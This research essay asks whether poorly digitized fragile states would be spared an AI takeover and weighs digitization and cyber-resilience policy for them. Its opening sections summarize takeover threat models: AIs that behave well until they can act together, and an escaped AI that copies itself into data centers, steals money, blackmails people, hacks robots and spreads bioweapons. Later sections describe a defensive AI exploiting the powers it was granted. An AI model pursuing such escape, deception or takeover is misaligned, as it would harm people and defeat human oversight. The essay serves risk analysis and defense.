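### Many copies acting together

Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay imagines AIs that are no smarter than people but extremely numerous. His estimate of how many copies the developer could run assumes that training the first human-level AI takes about 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second:

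10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

That is enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year, though both inputs are rough guesses from 2022. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

In Karnofsky's main scenario, companies and perhaps armies put AIs to work everywhere. The AIs mostly behave well while their numbers grow, waiting for the right moment to act together. A fragile state would have few AIs to turn against it from within. But Karnofsky argues that the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. A country with few computers, little industry and a weak army would add little to either side.

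If AIs already held the weapons and factories of the richest states, low digitization would at most delay their control of a fragile state. They could take its capital whenever they wanted, and nothing its government had done would change the result.

### An escaped AI that gains robots

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a takeover that starts when one person releases a capable AI without safeguards. The AI copies itself into scattered data centers, steals money online as North Korea has done, and blackmails opponents with what it finds in their private messages. It then hacks humanoid robots, uses them to spread biological weapons, and slowly rebuilds industry under its control. The paper presents this as one simplified scenario, and the robots it requires were still rudimentary when the paper was written.

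The hacking would largely bypass a country with few data centers and no robots, but a disease would not. Ebola spread in Guinea for about three months before anyone identified it in March 2014. It went on to kill more than 11,000 people, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, where few people were online. The outbreak was natural, but it is evidence that a poorly networked country can still be well connected by road and slow to notice an epidemic.

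Truly isolated villages might do better. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND, a US research institute, describes how his team tested the idea that people are too numerous, adaptable and dispersed for an AI to wipe out. They concluded that detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. A combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. Isolation would not protect people from the most powerful industrial greenhouse gases, however, and the team found that enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable.

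These calculations are about extinction, but people can survive without keeping any power. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that humanity could remain numerous and even prosperous while permanently losing influence over its future. The people of a remote district might survive yet have no say in anything that happens beyond it.

### Would an AI leave harmless people alone?

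Some forecasters expect an AI to ignore remote populations because they pose no threat. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article by the educational site AISafety.info, reports this view but argues that the AI's growing industry would eventually reach them anyway, perhaps by covering the land with power plants and factories or by heating the planet beyond what people can stand. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* adds that an AI firmly in control would have no reason to hurry.

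Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* offers numbers, with a warning that they are very speculative. If misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, the author guesses, about half of the people alive would die on average, and there would be a 25% chance of extinction. The deaths would have three main causes:

- killing that helps the AIs gain or keep power
- industrial expansion that destroys what people need to live
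- an active wish to kill people or change them beyond recognition

Being harmless protects people mainly against the first cause. The notes put expected deaths from industrial expansion alone at about 30% of people. By these guesses, if a fragile state's population escaped every death from the first cause, each person's chance of dying would fall from about 50% to roughly a third. That is a large benefit, but it is the most harmlessness could provide, and the survivors would still be powerless.

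Whether people survived the industrial expansion would depend mainly on what the AIs wanted. A Redwood Research author thinks that keeping humans alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, so AIs that cared about people even slightly might keep them alive.

Others expect an outcome at one end of this range. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because people would fight back. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is the bleakest, holding that a misaligned superintelligence would cause extinction no matter which country built it. If so, no level of digitization would save anyone. The paper lists its extinction claim among the assumptions that would change its plans if they proved wrong.

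### A slow loss of influence

A takeover might also happen without an attack. In what researchers call gradual disempowerment, AI replaces workers, then managers, and eventually much of government. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar process, in which companies that refuse to rely on AI lose to competitors that do. Each decision saves time or money, but in the end people cannot switch the systems off without losing their livelihoods. Governments also have less reason to listen to citizens whose work, taxes and military service they no longer need.

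Farmers and market traders in a fragile state might be among the last people AI replaces, so low digitization could preserve much of daily life for a while. This delay isn't certain, because a government at war may adopt AI early to fill in for missing officials. Some governments are also funded by oil, minerals or aid instead of taxes, so their citizens already have less influence over them.

The country would lose influence abroad much sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that national power may come to depend on access to AI chips rather than on wealth and population. In that case, a country with many workers but hardly any chips would have little to bargain with. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) predicts that AI will affect the Global South very differently from countries that are already powerful, and describes such effects as visible in today's systems.

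Money from relatives abroad would also be at risk. If AI took over the jobs of Somali drivers and Sudanese clerks in richer countries, their families would lose income even if AI controlled no computers in Mogadishu or Khartoum. This is a prediction, but families do depend on these transfers, as was clear when Sudan's 2024 blackout cut them off.

### Food, fuel, medicine and aid

The best numerical case that poor countries would suffer less comes from farming. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) modeled harvests of corn, rice, soybeans and wheat after a worldwide loss of electricity, which coordinated cyberattacks could cause. In their model, farmers use up their stored fuel, fertilizer and pesticides in the first year and have none after that.

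Average yields in Africa fall by about 26%, with little difference between the first year and later years. In North America and Oceania, they fall by about 30% in the first year and almost 48% afterward. Farmers who use little fertilizer and machinery lose less when supplies stop. *Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more in the high-yielding areas* finds a similar pattern for shortages of farm supplies in general.

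A place that loses a smaller percentage of its crop can still end up hungrier. A field that yields 2 tons and loses 26% is left with about 1.5 tons, while one that yields 10 tons and loses 48% still has 5.2. Moersdorf and colleagues also assume that some transport keeps working, and warn that less industrialized countries would probably suffer from failures elsewhere because they are part of the same global food system.

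Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) modeled the same kind of infrastructure collapse in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* and found that most countries would lose between a quarter and a half of their food imports. That would be especially dangerous for a country like Yemen, which buys most of its wheat abroad. The losses could be worse if governments panicked and banned exports. *Trade collapse*, a blog post on the research, explains that one country's ban can lead its neighbors to impose their own, until most people can't buy food even though it exists.

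Both models concern a world without electricity. An AI would need electricity too, so it might keep power plants and fertilizer factories running and decide who received their output. The models are therefore evidence of how much countries depend on industry, not forecasts of an AI takeover.

Wars and aid cuts show more directly what outside control of supplies can do. In November 2017, the Saudi-led coalition closed Yemen's ports and airports after the Houthis fired a missile at Riyadh. Within two weeks, three Yemeni cities had run out of fuel to pump clean water. Yemen's low internet use did not protect the pumps, because the coalition could stop them without hacking. But the Houthis kept control of the capital, so cutting off supplies can badly hurt a population without giving the attacker control of the country.

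Other supplies are just as hard to replace. South Sudan exports crude oil but imports nearly all of its gasoline and diesel. Most African countries import most of their medicines, so a clinic that keeps its files on paper would still run out of insulin if imports stopped. Foreign governments can also cut off aid. When the US government froze foreign aid in January 2025, hundreds of volunteer kitchens in Sudan closed within weeks. An AI that controlled the donor countries might stop such payments simply because it had other uses for the money.

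### What would a fragile state be worth to an AI?

An AI might not find such a state worth taking, because the state could offer it little computing power. If AI chips are the basis of power, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue, an AI would have more reason to take the countries that make and house them. A large AI data center can use more electricity than all of South Sudan's power plants produce. Taking over the government would also mean paying soldiers and dealing with rival militias.

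A fragile state may have valuable minerals, but an AI with money could buy them. Foreign companies have bought copper and cobalt from the Democratic Republic of the Congo through years of conflict without governing the country. Those companies are run by people, but an AI would have the same choice.

On the other hand, even a very weak government has legal powers that no company has. It can issue passports, charter banks, import equipment in its own name and refuse entry to foreign police. It could therefore shelter the kind of AI headquarters Karnofsky describes, which might house a huge number of AI copies in a small space, possibly underground. The AIs could also spread across several sites. Other countries might notice the AIs gathering resources without realizing how dangerous they had become.

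Liberia's ship registry is evidence that outsiders can profit from a weak state's legal standing. Shipowners around the world register vessels there to sail under Liberia's flag. The registry kept operating from offices in Virginia through the civil wars of the 1990s and early 2000s, and it is now one of the largest in the world. Shipowners needed Liberia's legal recognition but not its roads, power plants or computers.

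The registry also shows that outsiders can get these benefits by contract. An AI could gain a foothold without a takeover by paying a government for licenses and land. It might prefer this to replacing the government, especially since the country could lose its foreign recognition if the AI visibly seized power.

Legal standing would protect that foothold better against foreign courts and police than against missiles. The United States has carried out hundreds of airstrikes in Somalia. Hendrycks and colleagues expect powerful states to sabotage or bomb AI projects that threaten them. They also want governments to track advanced chips and keep them away from terrorists and small pariah states. If governments did that well, a fragile state would have trouble getting enough chips to fill a data center, even with the electricity to run it.

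A fragile state's legal standing would be most useful to an AI that still needed protection from other governments. After a worldwide takeover, no independent government would be left to recognize the state's passports or borders. Its land and minerals could still be useful, and the AI could take them without a license.

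## Should fragile states digitize less, or digitize differently?

The government of a fragile state can do almost nothing about an AI takeover that starts abroad, but it and its donors decide which domestic payments, records and services to digitize. The government could delay digitization, digitize quickly and add security later, or digitize only what people can both monitor and run by hand.

### What delay would cost poor households

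The benefits of digital payments are the main argument against delaying digitization. In Kenya, the mobile-money service M-Pesa lifted an estimated 194,000 households out of poverty, about 2% of the country's households, according to Under Development, a newsletter on poor countries. The poorest gained most, especially women.

Better evidence comes from a fragile state, Afghanistan under the Taliban. *Can Digital Aid Deliver During Humanitarian Crises?* (Callen, Fajardo-Steinhäuser and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial with 2,409 extremely poor households headed by women in three cities. One group received $45 every two weeks for two months in phone vouchers they could spend at local shops. The other received aid only later.

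Few of the women who got vouchers had much schooling, but 99.75% of them used the vouchers. Development experts and academics had predicted that 43% would. An index of how well the households ate rose by half a standard deviation. Fewer than 2% of the women reported that anyone had tried to take a share of the money, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had succeeded.

Because the other group had no aid during the trial, these gains don't show that digital aid feeds people better than cash does. The case for phones over cash is their lower delivery cost, 6.7 cents per dollar of aid compared with the World Food Programme's worldwide figure of 17 cents for cash-based aid. On $100 million of aid, the difference would be $10.3 million, enough to give the same two months of vouchers to more than 50,000 additional households. Costs would probably be higher outside the cities, since the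 program needed phones, participating shops and enough food on sale.

Delaying AI would probably harm poor countries less than delaying digital payments. *Under Development* argues that AI will help them less than mobile phones did, because they lack the electricity, data and skills it requires. In a South African screening study, for example, an AI model for detecting tuberculosis that had worked elsewhere flagged only about 25% of abnormal X-rays. A government could therefore welcome mobile money and still keep AI out of its army and intelligence service, where a misaligned system could gain the most authority.

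### Delaying digitization

Delaying digitization keeps exposure low and has few drawbacks at first. But a government can delay only its own systems. Somalis and Sudanese adopted phone payments without waiting for a state plan, and Starlink terminals spread in Sudan despite a ban. If the state keeps using paper while its citizens move their money by phone, the country becomes exposed anyway, and officials learn nothing about protecting networks.

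Raieste, Rebane and colleagues argue in *Government resilience in the digital age* that states without robust digital infrastructure risk collapse at the next disruption. Raieste works for Nortal, which builds digital government systems, so he has an interest in that conclusion. Digitization also adds risks. Estonia is the country best known for digitizing well, but Huismans, Lucas and colleagues point out in *Small State, Digital Giant* that its reliance on digital systems has created new vulnerabilities.

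Delay makes most sense for systems whose failure nobody could undo, such as Afghanistan's searchable payroll of soldiers and police, which the Taliban inherited.

### Digitizing quickly and adding security later

This option brings the benefits soonest. Speed can be the right choice in a famine, because delay is certain to hurt hungry families, while a cyberattack might never happen.

The risk is that the security is never added. A donor may pay for a new tax system but not for the people who must update it ten years later. The World Bank instead promotes "cybersecurity by design", which means building safeguards into a project from the start. The World Bank's *Beyond just IT* reports an estimate that a developing country could raise its GDP per person by 1.5% if it moved from the quarter of countries with the most cyber incidents to the quarter with the fewest. That estimate comes from the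 same research program that found statistically weak links between incidents and income.

Haste also makes it easier to buy the wrong systems. The Atlantic Council's *The impact of corruption on cybersecurity* (2024) urges governments in the Global South to reduce corruption when buying critical network software. War adds to the pressure to hurry, and Kempkey and colleagues think governments at war may deploy less well-aligned AI if making it safer means giving up speed or capability.

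### Digitizing only what people can monitor and run by hand

Under this option, officials check whether anyone would notice if an intruder changed a new system, and whether staff could carry on without it. A clinic's vaccination records might pass both tests if nurses print them every week and compare them with the stock of vaccine. This approach duplicates work and loses some of the benefits of digitizing.

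The Afghan payment platform HesabPay only partly passes. It records every transaction on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, so outsiders can check the record without seeing customers' names. But the company holds the digital keys to its customers' accounts, and an intruder who stole them could make payments that looked genuine. The platform also has no manual version, so a phone network shutdown like the one the Taliban imposed in 2025 would stop payments.

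A strict version of the rule would therefore have blocked a program that helped hungry people. A looser version would accept a fallback outside the system, such as an agreement with shopkeepers to take paper vouchers when the network fails. Donors would probably have to pay for this fallback. About 80% of the women in the Afghan trial would not have paid a 2.5% fee for the option of withdrawing cash, which was sensible for each of them but suggests that users won't fund a fallback for the whole country.

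### Estonia's Minimum Viable State

*National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed Estonian proposal for choosing what to protect. It describes how a small state can defend itself against far larger attackers, as Estonia has done since a wave of cyberattacks in 2007. Its authors include senior officials, bankers, academics and two Nortal employees. The Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs calls the paper a contribution to debate, so it is not law.

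AI lets attackers try many targets with little effort, while defenders must protect every way in. The average time between the disclosure of a widely exploited software flaw and its first use by attackers fell from about two months in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. A state that spreads its defenses evenly across all its systems will therefore protect none of them well.

Raieste and colleagues want each state to identify its Minimum Viable State, the few functions it cannot lose even for an hour. However politically important it is, a function qualifies only if losing it would, within minutes or hours, directly threaten life, public order, constitutional government, the state's authority, the settlement of payments or trust across the nation. It must also have no acceptable reduced version.

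| Tier | Examples | Tolerable outage |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum Viable State | Population and property registers, power and water control, emergency lines, core payments | Minutes |
| Essential services | Taxes, benefits, customs, ports, most health care | Hours to days |
| Wider economy | Small businesses, local government back offices | Single failures are tolerable |

For each function in the top tier, the government decides who will supply it: the state itself, a regulated domestic company, allies under a treaty, or a commercial seller whose contract lets the state inspect the service and end the agreement. It records what the function depends on and what would replace each dependency. Then it rehearses the replacement on a published schedule, because an untested fallback may not work. In 2017, a flaw in the chips of Estonian identity cards forced the government to suspend the certificates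 on about 750,000 of them. The country kept working because people had other ways to prove their identity.

The paper's other policies cover shared services for identity and signatures, minimum security rules, faster legal powers for defenders, training for the whole population, and quick disclosure of attacks. Estonia's national security planning also extends beyond cyberattacks. According to ERR News' *Estonia must be self-sufficient for 30 days if outside links severed*, the country should be able to manage alone for a month.

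Raieste and colleagues mainly have in mind attackers who want a country to look broken. A hidden AI might keep every service running, so nothing would trigger the fallback. Rehearsing the fallback could still help by making it easier to act on suspicion. A ministry that ran its payroll by hand last month can switch off the payroll server for a week and inspect it, without first proving that anything is wrong.

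One of their smaller recommendations applies directly to misaligned AI. They would give software agents credentials for a single job and revoke them when the job ends, which would make it harder for an AI adviser in a ministry to build up lasting access.

### What a country with little money could copy

Drawing up the list of essential functions takes little more than officials' time, but a fragile state's list should look different from Estonia's. In Sudan, phone networks and payment apps would come first, since the 2024 blackout left volunteer kitchens unable to buy food. A land registry that still works from paper would not need to be there.

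A government can also shorten the list of top-tier functions by giving some of them an acceptable reduced version. For example, keeping enough cash in provincial towns might take everyday payments off the list. That could cost less than making a payment network nearly unbreakable, though someone would have to guard the cash.

Several other parts are cheap:

- a written record of who supplies each essential service and what would replace it
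- retiring old systems that no one looks after and closing internet connections that no one needs
- one response team for all ministries instead of a small one in each
- one official channel per ministry, so that people can check whether an order or announcement is real

The last of these would help against an AI that impersonates officials, and a radio station could serve as the channel.

Independent audits, several parallel identity systems and a constantly updated map of every government computer are much harder to imitate, because they need specialists every year. Estonians who studied the problem also recommend keeping a second copy of the most important registers in a friendly country under a treaty, but a government without foreign recognition may be unable to sign one.

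Some of the measures Raieste and colleagues propose could be dangerous without working courts. They would let a regulator suspend unsafe systems and let defenders act immediately, with judges reviewing the decision afterward. In a country where armed groups already cut off phone networks to hurt their enemies, such powers could give them a legal excuse to do so. Participants in a fellowship described by the e-Governance Academy (eGA) warned that laws remain symbolic without the institutions to carry them out.

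When rival authorities each control part of a country, none of them can make the list for all of it. Phone companies and aid agencies could still make one for the services they run.

### Who could supply the missing specialists?

Keeping one analyst on duty day and night takes about five people. A government that employs three analysts can get outside help, but it then has to trust someone new with its systems.

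| Source of help | Who would have access | New dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared regional CERT | Specialists from neighboring countries | Neighbors' goodwill and donors' money |
| Foreign monitoring | A foreign company or government agency | Its contract terms and its home country's politics |
| AI-run defense | The AI, its supplier and whoever configures it | Computing power, electricity and the model's reliability |
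| Duties on AI developers | The developer, which can already see how people use its hosted models | Foreign lawmakers and regulators |

A regional team makes good use of rare skills. Six countries with three analysts each could together staff three posts around the clock, though none could staff even one alone. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger working together. But a regional analyst can't drive to a ministry and unplug a server. The GFCE, an international network for cyber aid, has its own regional hubs, yet its *Global Cyber Expertise Magazine* (2025) describes today's response systems as "above all, local".

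Neighbors may also contribute to a state's fragility, as in Sudan, where outside states back rival armies. Governments that distrust each other could still share malware warnings, which reveal much less than logs do.

Foreign monitoring can start sooner, because the analysts and tools already exist. But Raieste and colleagues warn that a foreign supplier can withdraw, slow down or reprice a service when the state needs it most. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US research institute, notes that Elon Musk has shown he can switch off Starlink, which Ukraine's army relies on.

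Dividing the work could limit that power. In the Afghan aid program, elected community councils chose the recipients, a US nonprofit managed the money and HesabPay carried out the payments. The councils told local Taliban officials about the program but gave them no say in who received aid. Monitoring could be split similarly, with a foreign company reading logs and raising alarms, and only local staff able to block accounts or change records.

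AI-run defense would reduce staffing needs the most, but it carries the most direct risk of takeover. To stop intruders quickly, a defensive AI needs to read logs across the government, isolate machines and revoke passwords. The same powers would help a misaligned AI take over, and the government would already have granted them. Raieste and colleagues would let AI contain minor incidents by itself within preset rules. They want more caution with serious ones because a false alarm could cut off a hospital or freeze payments.

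Access to the best defensive models is uncertain too, and US export limits have already interrupted it once. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it first restricted the model to a group of organizations that maintain critical software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Poor countries can benefit indirectly when such companies fix software that everyone uses, if someone installs the fixes. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the US security think tank CNAS, warns that the rising cost of running the most capable models could favor attackers, which would hurt poorly funded defenders most.

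Placing duties on AI developers would require the least from a fragile state. Stix and colleagues connect recent legal frameworks, including California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU AI Act, with growing attention to loss of control over AI. But voters in Chad or Yemen have no say in either law. Lawmakers could also require developers to warn any country where they find their models breaking into systems or working for an armed group. The country would need a contact who answers, since even Anthropic had trouble reaching one of the organizations its models had broken into.

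Such warnings have two gaps. A developer can't monitor how people use a model they have downloaded, and the government it warns may be the one misusing the model. In Mali, a warning about the surveillance platform would have gone to the state whose intelligence service uses it.

### What cybersecurity aid has achieved

Cybersecurity aid has produced agencies, laws, software and trained staff. Whether it has reduced harm is much less certain.

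Ghana is one of the World Bank's main success stories. Between 2014 and 2023, the Bank supported reforms there, including a national cybersecurity authority and a stronger response team. Ghana now ranks third in Africa on ITU's cybersecurity index. But the index mostly measures commitments, and the ranking doesn't show how much progress Ghana would have made without the aid.

The e-Governance Academy reports that its project helped Montenegro open a government cybersecurity operations center in October 2024 and gave two Albanian agencies software worth €155,500. The head of one of the agencies said the tools let its teams monitor and analyze threats much more effectively. He was in a position to know, but his view may have been influenced by the fact that the software was a gift.

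A British program ran projects in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa to train disadvantaged students and improve security at small businesses. The UK Government's *CSSF Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (23/24)* found that the program had achieved almost all of its planned outputs, but independent evaluation had only just begun. The reviewers suggested more technical work to protect critical infrastructure and public services, which would matter more for resisting an AI than general awareness courses.

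Even in Ukraine, where the effort was much larger, it was still unclear in 2024 how effective years of help from companies and volunteers had been. Columbia SIPA (2024), a US school of public policy, therefore published a framework for measuring that help.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure. GCSCC's *Cyber Capacity Building Impact Evaluation*, an Oxford project, finds no agreement on what counts as cyber capacity-building aid, whom it should help or what results to expect. IGF's *Cyber Capacity Building Impact Evaluation* (2022), a presentation on the same project, adds that theories of how such aid should work are underdeveloped and that evaluators apply their methods inconsistently. It gives the example of founding a response team. Donors can easily confirm that the team exists, but would have to test it to learn whether it finds intruders faster.

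The Afghan payment trial suggests one way to test whether aid improves the abilities a country needs against a hidden AI. A donor that can't protect every ministry at once could choose by lottery which ones get monitoring first, pay authorized testers to plant harmless intrusions in all of them, and compare how many the monitored and unmonitored ministries find and remove.
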